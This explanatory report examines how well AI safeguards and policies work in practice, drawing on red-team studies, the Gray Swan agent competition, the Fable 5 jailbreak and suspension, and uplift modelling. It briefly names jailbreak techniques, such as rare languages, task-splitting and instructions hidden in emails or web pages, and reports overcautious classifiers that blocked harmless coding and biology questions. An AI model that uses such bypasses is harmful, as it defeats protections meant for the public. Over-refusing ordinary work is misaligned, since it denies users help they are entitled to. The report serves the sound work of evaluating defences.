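# Testing whether measures against AI harms work in practice

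## What does it mean for an AI safeguard or policy to work?

AI systems can harm people. A chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in distress or help a fraudster write convincing messages, and a hiring tool can reject one group of applicants more often than another. A mitigation is any measure, technical or legal, meant to make such a harm less likely or less severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed mitigations from only 13 documents. Many of the entries did not specify which risk they were supposed to address, and the database has no information on whether the measures help.

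A safeguard is a technical measure inside or around an AI system that is meant to reduce harm. A typical example is a content filter, which checks the user's input and the model's output and blocks whatever scores as harmful. The filter often uses a classifier, a separate model that sorts text or images into harmful and harmless.

Policy mitigations act on people and organisations. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 sets transparency requirements for AI developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A filter acts directly on a harmful request, whereas a disclosure law works indirectly, and only if developers who have to publish their safety plans then write better ones or follow them more closely.

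A red team is a group that looks for failures in a system's safeguards by attacking it, before or during deployment. Red teams often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests its safeguards should refuse. Bengio and colleagues list several known methods, such as writing the request in a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps. If an agent's safeguards fail, it can take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text.

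### Efficacy and effectiveness

The word "works" can mean two things, which medical researchers distinguish. In 1967 Schwartz and Lellouch separated explanatory from pragmatic clinical trials, as *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* recounts. An explanatory trial measures efficacy, the effect of a treatment under carefully controlled conditions in a well-defined group of patients. A pragmatic trial measures effectiveness, the effect in routine practice on the mix of patients doctors see. *Tempering implementation optimism* phrases the distinction as two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?"

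The answers differ partly because some people never take the treatment or stop halfway. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* defines efficacy as a treatment's effect on people who receive it, and effectiveness as its effect on people who are offered it. It places the two on a continuum because most trials have features of both.

Efficacy is normally tested first. Flay, who formalised the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness, considered efficacy a precondition for any meaningful test of effectiveness. A drug that fails with precise dosing and constant supervision is unlikely to do better without them, but one that succeeds under those conditions may still fail in routine hospital care.

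The distinction between efficacy and effectiveness applies fairly well to AI. A filter's efficacy is the share of harmful requests it blocks when researchers test it on a fixed set of them in a correctly configured system. Its effectiveness is what it achieves across all the products and users it was meant for, including those at companies that never installed it or turned it off because customers complained. A law's efficacy is harder to picture, but it would be the reduction in harm if every company obeyed. Its effectiveness is the reduction in harm given how companies actually comply and how inspectors actually enforce it.

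### Compared with what?

Any claim that a measure works compares what happened with what would have happened without it. A blocked request, for example, is weak evidence that a filter prevented harm. The person may have been idly curious, may have found the same text through a search engine a minute later, or might have been refused by the model even without the filter. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, so a study has to use a substitute, such as a control group, a similar state without such a law, or the same product in an earlier month.

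The choice of comparison group changes what a trial tests. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells Schwartz and Lellouch's own example, a cancer drug that patients take for 30 days to make radiotherapy work better. In an explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days, perhaps on a placebo. In a pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they would in ordinary care. A drug that sensitises tumours could produce better results than waiting without it but worse results than starting radiotherapy at once, because a month's delay may itself do harm.

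In an invented AI example, a model with no safeguards complies with all 100 harmful requests in a test. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline such requests, reduces that number to 20, and adding a filter reduces it to 5. The finished product therefore stops 95% of the requests that the model with no safeguards would have complied with. But the developer would have released the refusal-trained model anyway, and measured against that model, the filter stops 15 more requests out of the 100. Both figures are correct, so a company can report the one it prefers.

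AI researchers already apply this reasoning to risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose. An uplift study estimates this kind of difference by comparing how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline, such as the internet without AI. The same design can test a safeguard by giving one group the model with the safeguard and another group the model without it.

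### From the measure to the outcome

Several steps lie between a measure and a reduction in harm, and people regularly treat evidence that one step succeeded as proof that the next one did. The table shows what would count as evidence at each step for a content filter and for a law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

| Step | Content filter | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
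| The measure exists | Technical documentation, or a demonstration that the filter runs | The text of the law and the date it takes effect |
| People apply it | The share of products and traffic that pass through a working filter | The share of developers in scope that file complete and accurate reports |
| It resists pressure | Red-team results, with the hours and attempts that went into them | A search for firms that restructure, relabel a product or file empty reports to escape the duty |
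| It reduces exposure | How much harmful output people obtain from all tools together, against a group or period without the filter | Changes in what developers release, against developers outside the law |
| It reduces harm | Frauds, injuries or other outcomes, against a comparison group | The same outcomes, against places with no such law |

Documents are enough to answer only the question in the top row. Finding out whether a measure is applied requires two proportions. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that the measure reaches, and compliance is the share of covered cases in which somebody applies it.

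In public health programmes, more people may receive a treatment than take it. *Compliance with anthelmintic treatment in the neglected tropical diseases control programmes*, a review of mass treatment against parasitic worms, cites an earlier review of 36 studies in which coverage ranged from 48.8% to 98.8%. Compliance was on average 22% lower, because some people who received the drug did not swallow it. Counting the tablets handed out therefore overestimates how many people were treated, and counting published AI safety plans can similarly overestimate how many are followed.

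The losses also compound. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, uses the term "effectiveness decay" for what an intervention loses at successive levels of a health system, and recommends locating the largest loss and then testing ways to recover it. In the field study *Access to artemisinin combination therapy for malaria in remote areas of Cambodia*, researchers multiplied the probability that a patient received an efficacious drug by the probability that the patient took it properly. The product was 9% in areas without a special programme, 19% in areas with outreach and 40% in areas with village malaria workers. Among patients who got the combination of artesunate and mefloquine, 77% (34 of 44) took it properly. At that rate, at most about one patient in eight can have received the combination in areas without a special programme.

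Medicine is a poor guide to testing safeguards in one respect, because patients do not usually try to defeat the drug, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime will try to defeat the filter and will change tactics when an attempt fails. To measure how well a safeguard resists such pressure, testers need to do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7%. A safeguard that stops 93 of 100 single attempts may therefore stop only half of the attackers who try ten times, so a test result means little unless readers know whether it counts attempts or attackers.

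Measuring exposure means accounting for displacement, which is harm that moves to another tool, place or method when a measure blocks one route. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an obvious alternative for someone whom a commercial chatbot has refused. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that these models' capabilities were less than a year behind those of the leading closed models. Another route therefore exists, but a developer that sees only its own traffic cannot tell how many people take it.

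### A worked example

An invented filter shows how fast a good trial result can shrink. In the trial it stops 90% of harmful requests. It covers 50% of use, because the rest runs through products that do not have it, and operators keep it switched on in 80% of the covered cases. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 500 arrive at a covered product, 400 meet a filter that is on, and the filter stops 360:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.36, or 36%

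Suppose a quarter of those 360 then succeed elsewhere. Ninety requests have merely moved, and the net reduction is 270:

0.36 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.27, or 27%

The 90% and the 27% are both correct figures for the same filter. In this example, extending the filter to more use would help more than improving it. Improving the filter from 90% to 99% would raise the net reduction to just under 30%, while extending the unimproved filter from 50% to 80% of use would raise it to about 43%.

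Simply multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. It also assumes that harmful requests are as common in covered use as in uncovered use, that operators don't switch the filter off more often where such requests arrive, and that the filter catches the same share in the field as it did in the trial. None of these assumptions is safe. If people with bad intentions seek out the half of use that has no filter, and three quarters of the harmful requests come through it, then only 250 of the 1,000 reach a covered product. Of these, 200 meet a working filter, which stops 180. If a quarter of those stopped still succeed elsewhere, as before, the net reduction is 13.5%, half the original estimate.

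The product can also understate the effect if operators with the riskiest customers are the most careful to keep the filter on. The Cambodian researchers had to make a similar assumption because their samples were small, so they applied one pooled adherence rate for each drug to all three kinds of area.

Even if the 27% figure is correct, it measures exposure. Harm would also fall by 27% only if the requests the filter stopped were, on average, as dangerous as the ones that got through.

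### How much is known about current safeguards

Most of these factors have no reliable values for the safeguards now in use. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 report that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". They attribute this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which makes it difficult to tell how much the practices reduce risk or how consistently developers follow them. They add that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

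This verdict is uncertain rather than negative. In the same report, Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harms and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. They also warn that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, since adoption and implementation vary between developers and settings. In the worked example, that warning applies to the 50% and the 80%. They find it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements, including Senate Bill 53, affect company practice or actual risk. Their evidence runs to December 2025.

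Bengio and colleagues had reached a similar judgement in the November 2025 update, calling the overall effectiveness of current measures uncertain and noting significant disagreement about whether the measures are appropriate or sufficient. They attributed the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and methods for assessing how safeguards perform in the real world over time. Part of the problem also seems to be that few organisations check how well their safeguards work. The update cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 20 organisations in a voluntary reporting scheme set up by the G7 group of countries. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

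## How well do the safeguards of AI models withstand expert attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading AI models since November 2023. In February 2025 it published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step procedure that developers can use to check their safeguards against misuse. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published a large test of its own safeguards a month earlier. The test shows what most of the steps involve, although it did not follow the procedure.

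### The five steps in a real test

A test of safeguards starts with a requirement stating what they must prevent, because this determines what counts as a failure. If a usage policy forbids cyberattacks, for example, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The Institute advises developers to also state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop non-experts from getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful requests. They reasoned that an occasional leaked answer adds little danger, because a non-expert cannot check it and needs detailed help with most of a long series of steps. A system can therefore leak some harmful text and still meet their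 requirement.

Next, the developer describes the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access to a model from obtaining harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Anthropic tested two system safeguards, a classifier that checked the user's input and another that checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which the company calls a constitution.

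Evidence can come from red teams, fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks. The Institute recommends that outsiders gather this evidence or at least assess it. Sharma and colleagues recruited their red team through HackerOne, a platform that pays people who find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 participated actively. From usage logs, they estimated that the participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Each participant had to get answers to ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

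None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. They think some of the higher scores came from weaknesses in the grading, which rewarded long answers with little useful content. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a programming error had let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues count this as a fault in the installation and not in the classifier, which is fair when assessing the classifier, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

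In the last two steps, developers check whether the safeguards will stay effective and whether they are sufficient. Safeguards that work on release day can fail when someone invents a new jailbreak, so the Institute wants developers to test again at regular intervals. It also wants them to combine all the evidence into a written justification, have outsiders criticise it and, where possible, publish a version without the sensitive details. The system that Anthropic's red team attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, so Anthropic could not have justified releasing it, however well it resisted attacks.

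### Harmless requests refused and computing cost

Red-team results need to be read alongside the false positive rate, because a safeguard could stop every attack by refusing every request. Sharma and colleagues built another system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and recalibrated thresholds, this time only for chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%.

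The red team did not attack this cheaper system. The paper's abstract gives the thousands of hours of human effort and the low cost within a few lines of each other, but they are results for two different systems. In 2025 Anthropic had shown that one set of classifiers could resist determined people and that another could be affordable, but not yet that the same classifiers could do both.

The figures for attacks stopped also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. On a sample of the red team's prompts, a model with refusal training but no classifiers gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and the two classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. On the generated attacks, a closely related model without classifiers had failed 86% of the time, so neither 14% nor 86% is a general failure rate. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful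 answers to only about 16% of the red team's prompts, probably because participants had reworded their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

### The same design a year later

Anthropic tested the design again and found that people could break it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran further bounty programmes with eight target questions (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They counted a high-risk weakness whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 such weaknesses in their version of the 2025 design. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates.

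The researchers then replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. To save money, they later added a cheaper classifier that screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. In the final version, this first classifier is a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four systems.

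| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

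The final version needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the 2025 design added to running the model. Most of the drop in false positives came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

The gain in robustness is plausible but rests on few discovered weaknesses. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk weakness. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the discoveries as independent, and the programmes also used different models and partly different questions and rewards. The zeros in the table need similar caution, because expert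 red teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

The 2025 design blocked more than 95% of the generated attacks, but people then found four universal jailbreaks against a later version of it. Sharma and colleagues had kept the techniques in the test out of the training data and included some that were entirely new. But the test used a list of attacks, so it didn't show how the design would hold up against a person who changes tactics when an attack fails.

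Attack lists also become less informative as developers use them. Once a list is public, developers can train their classifiers on it, deliberately or because the text ends up in their training data, which raises scores without improving protection against new attacks. A fixed list is still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, or for comparing two versions with little effort, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to break the safeguards.

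### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634), and an even chance in 69. To keep the overall chance to 1% across 100 attempts, a safeguard would have to stop all but about one attempt in 10,000.

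Real attempts are rarely independent, so assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that one technique in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries each technique once is certain to succeed. One who picks a technique at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance. Attackers who learn from their failures move closer to the first case. An operator can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts after a few blocked requests, which is one reason to test access safeguards together with filters.

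*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design and results of a public competition that shows the effect of repeated attacks on AI agents in practice. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as an assistant with access to medical records. They tried to make the agents break their operators' rules by leaking private data, taking forbidden actions, producing prohibited content or adopting unauthorised goals. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

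The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate per session, in which a participant could try several times, was 12.7%. Every model repeatedly broke its rules for every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent was going to read, such as a web page or an email, and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. A filter that screens only what the user types would miss the hidden instructions.

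The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per target behaviour, the models broke their rules for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models came close to 100%. This is about what the formula predicts, since even a 20% chance per attempt gives 89% over ten independent attempts. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the results reflect what a well-informed attacker could achieve and overstate what a beginner would. Because the tools were simulated and the violations varied in seriousness, a high success rate shows that an agent's rules are easy to break, but not how much damage would follow.

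### The rise in expert time

The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, often in partnership with the companies that built them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

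Some systems took the experts more work to break than others. The Institute compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The earlier one took 10 minutes of expert time to break, and the later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute attributes the progress to several companies' added layers of protection, including classifiers like Anthropic's, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

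The comparison shows that a developer can make a skilled attacker's job much harder between two releases. It doesn't establish a trend, because it has only two data points, both from one of the most heavily defended areas. The two times also measure somewhat different work, since the expert found and applied a public jailbreak for the earlier system but had to invent a new one for the later system. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes until the developer fixed the flaw. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but the 40-fold figure doesn't measure this, or how much harm is prevented when an attack takes an expert seven hours.

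Protection also varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted attacks for many hours. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests unrelated to biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a defended category. More capable models were not reliably safer. Using data from the agent competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

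Cunningham and colleagues reported later figures in January 2026. The only universal jailbreak against their exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. The only high-risk weakness found in the final version took 30 hours and was not universal. These times come from bounty hunters, mostly by their own estimates, and cannot be combined with the Institute's in one series. Still, they suggest that a successful attack on the best-defended systems now takes days of work.

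### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a leading model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of partners uses for cyber defence, but has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

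The government imposed the export control on Anthropic because of concerns about Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past them that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, the government held that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic disagreed, reporting that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, although the safeguard still failed to block a request that Anthropic had meant it to stop.

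The dispute was about the Institute's first step, deciding what the safeguards must prevent, and its last, deciding how much evidence is enough. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that only reproduces what other models already do would score low on the first criterion.

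Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. That figure covers only this one known technique. The company also reports that no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had been discovered by 30 June, but by then ordinary users had had access for only about three days. The commerce secretary reserved the right, in a letter to Anthropic, to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

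The extra protection inconvenienced users because Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. The new classifier flagged even more routine coding and debugging work. Anthropic has since relaxed some of these limits. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Many of the affected questions concerned everyday health or schoolwork.

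Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that false positives in cybersecurity fell by 60% in the next version. Part of that fall came from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Requests that used to count as ambiguous are now permitted, so the 60% can't be read as a gain in the classifier's accuracy. Judging either update would also require knowing how many harmful requests the relaxed safeguards miss.

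### Models that anyone can download

All the safeguards described so far depend on the developer running the model. Users of an open-weight model run it on their own computers, so they can leave out any external filter. The UK AI Security Institute also found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training. The developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

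In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards). Before training, they searched the text for terms related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, had a classifier review those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

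The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology that could help someone develop weapons. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they performed no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

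One of those earlier protections, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. It quickly lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, but filtering remained effective. Open-weight safeguards need to withstand this kind of fine-tuning because many users adapt models for innocent purposes and would otherwise remove the protection accidentally.

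The researchers tried attacks of up to 10,000 steps, and one attack of that length took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A well-funded group could go much further. The tests also measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out, and the result may not hold for far larger models. Filtering seems best suited to specialised knowledge found in a small share of documents. When a harm needs only ordinary skill, such as writing a persuasive fraudulent email, there is no obvious material to filter out.

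Besides filtering the training text, the team tried adding false information about biological threats to it, hoping to make relearning harder. They found no convincing benefit, and the models' scores on the dangerous questions often rose.

Models trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. The researchers note that such an attack may add little danger if the passage comes from a search engine, because the person could have read it without the model.

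## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of harm prevented?

A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm that delay would prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "uplift model" that converts the measured time into an estimate of harm prevented. Uplift here means the expected harm that releasing an AI assistant adds in a year, compared with not releasing it.

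The model covers novices trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The paper defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt takes weeks or months, so its outcome depends partly on how long the person keeps going. An assistant without safeguards improves a novice's chances by saving time. Safeguards slow the novice down again, since getting around them means looking for jailbreaks, rewording requests and replacing banned accounts.

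### The equations

The model has four main inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that people are willing to invest
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time *t*

The expected damage per year, or risk, is

R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

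The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, with the chance at each length of time weighted by the share of people who spend that long trying. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage per year.

There are three versions of *p*(*t*): one for a world without the assistant, one for the assistant without safeguards, and one for the assistant with them. Uplift is the difference between two of the resulting risks:

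U = R(with safeguards) − R(no AI)

The harm that the safeguards prevent is also a difference, R(without safeguards) − R(with safeguards). The paper's formula for R(no AI) uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for the case without AI, and the printed formula would make the uplift of any protected assistant zero or negative.

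Safeguards enter the model as a delay:

*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered, *Q* is the number a novice would make per month without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the total extra time spent evading the safeguards, which red teams estimate by timing their own attempts. Suppose a novice would make 20 useful requests a month to an unprotected assistant, or 60 in three months. If evading the safeguards adds three months to getting those 60 answered, the novice needs six months to reach the same chance of success they would have had after three.

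### A worked example

In this invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year. The table shows how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed.

| Time invested | Share of people | Success, no AI | Success, AI without safeguards | Success, AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.07** | **0.42** | **0.18** |

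Without AI, for example, the expected number of successes is 10 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.07 per year, or about one every 14 years. The unprotected assistant adds 0.35 successes a year. With safeguards it adds 0.11, so the safeguards prevent 0.24 of those 0.35 successes, or about 69%.

That percentage doesn't depend on *a* or *D*, as long as both stay the same in all three cases. This helps because nobody knows how many people attempt such things or how much damage a success would do. But to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer needs the absolute figure, which depends on both.

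If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, the delay disappears and the expected number of successes eventually returns to 0.42, which means the safeguards prevent no harm even though they are still running.

A universal jailbreak does much of this damage even if its discoverer never shares it. Suppose that each novice needs one week to find one and can then use it indefinitely. If the success curves are straight lines between the points in the table, the expected number of successes is about 0.39, and the safeguards remove only 9% of what the assistant added. The harm prevented therefore depends on whether an attacker has to get around the safeguards once or repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer checks users' identities, bans accounts that make repeated suspicious requests, and retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so that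 attackers have to keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

### How quickly the developer has to react

Because safeguards can fail after release, the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working and continuously recalculates the risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed an agreed threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. Whether it is short enough depends on how long an attempt to cause harm takes.

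In one simulation, novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. Risk then rises quickly and eventually levels off at a higher level. With the example settings, risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month stays below it.

The simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves exactly like the unprotected version. It also assumes that people partway through an attempt continue from the chance of success they have already reached. In the worked example, someone who has spent three months working against the safeguards has a 2% chance of success. If the jailbreak then appears and the person continues for three more months, the chance rises to about 9%. It would have been 6% if the safeguards had held and 12% if there had never been any.

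The third assumption, that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when, is harder to accept. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and risk would then rise faster than in the simulation.

A month is far too long if an attacker can do serious harm within a few days or with a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. Their method suits long projects that need a lot of help, and it would be a poor way to estimate the harm from, say, a fraudster who needs one convincing email.

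### What the model assumes

The model itself depends on six further assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but think a developer can set the inputs so that any error leads to an overestimate of the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they invest at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
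4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
5. Safeguards slow novices down but do not change which requests they make, or in what order.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The second assumption may underestimate what safeguards achieve. If an unprotected assistant led five more people a year to try, there would be 15 attempts and 0.63 expected successes. Safeguards that deterred those five people would prevent 0.45 expected successes instead of 0.24.

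Displacement, by contrast, lowers the estimate. In the "no AI" case, only this one assistant is unavailable, so novices can still use other companies' models or open-weight ones. Suppose those alternatives alone would give them 0.25 expected successes a year. Anyone the safeguards block can switch, so the total cannot fall below 0.25 and the safeguards prevent at most 0.17. As the alternatives improve, the same safeguards on the same assistant prevent less.

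To avoid understating risk, experts might double their estimate of how often people succeed with the unprotected assistant. The model derives the protected curve from the unprotected one, so both double, and so does the harm that the safeguards appear to prevent, from 0.24 to 0.48 successes. An estimate that is cautious for a release decision can therefore overstate the benefit when a company wants to show how much harm its safeguards prevent.

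Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right if people use it to find out which inputs matter most. But the 69% in the example is only as reliable as the nine success probabilities used to calculate it.

### From the estimate to a safety case

The model is meant to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a set threshold. To support this claim, the developer has to argue that the assistant could raise that risk significantly only by helping novices along the route the developer studied, and that the developer's evaluation does not understate the danger. The developer also has to argue that it will react within a month and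 that nobody will remove the safeguards.

Some of these claims have fairly concrete evidence. For example, the developer can show that its red teamers are more skilled than novices, earn a lot for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. For other claims, including the choice of harmful requests and nearly all the numbers in the uplift model, the evidence listed is "expert assessment". Writing the argument out shows where it relies on expert judgment, so a critic can challenge a specific claim.

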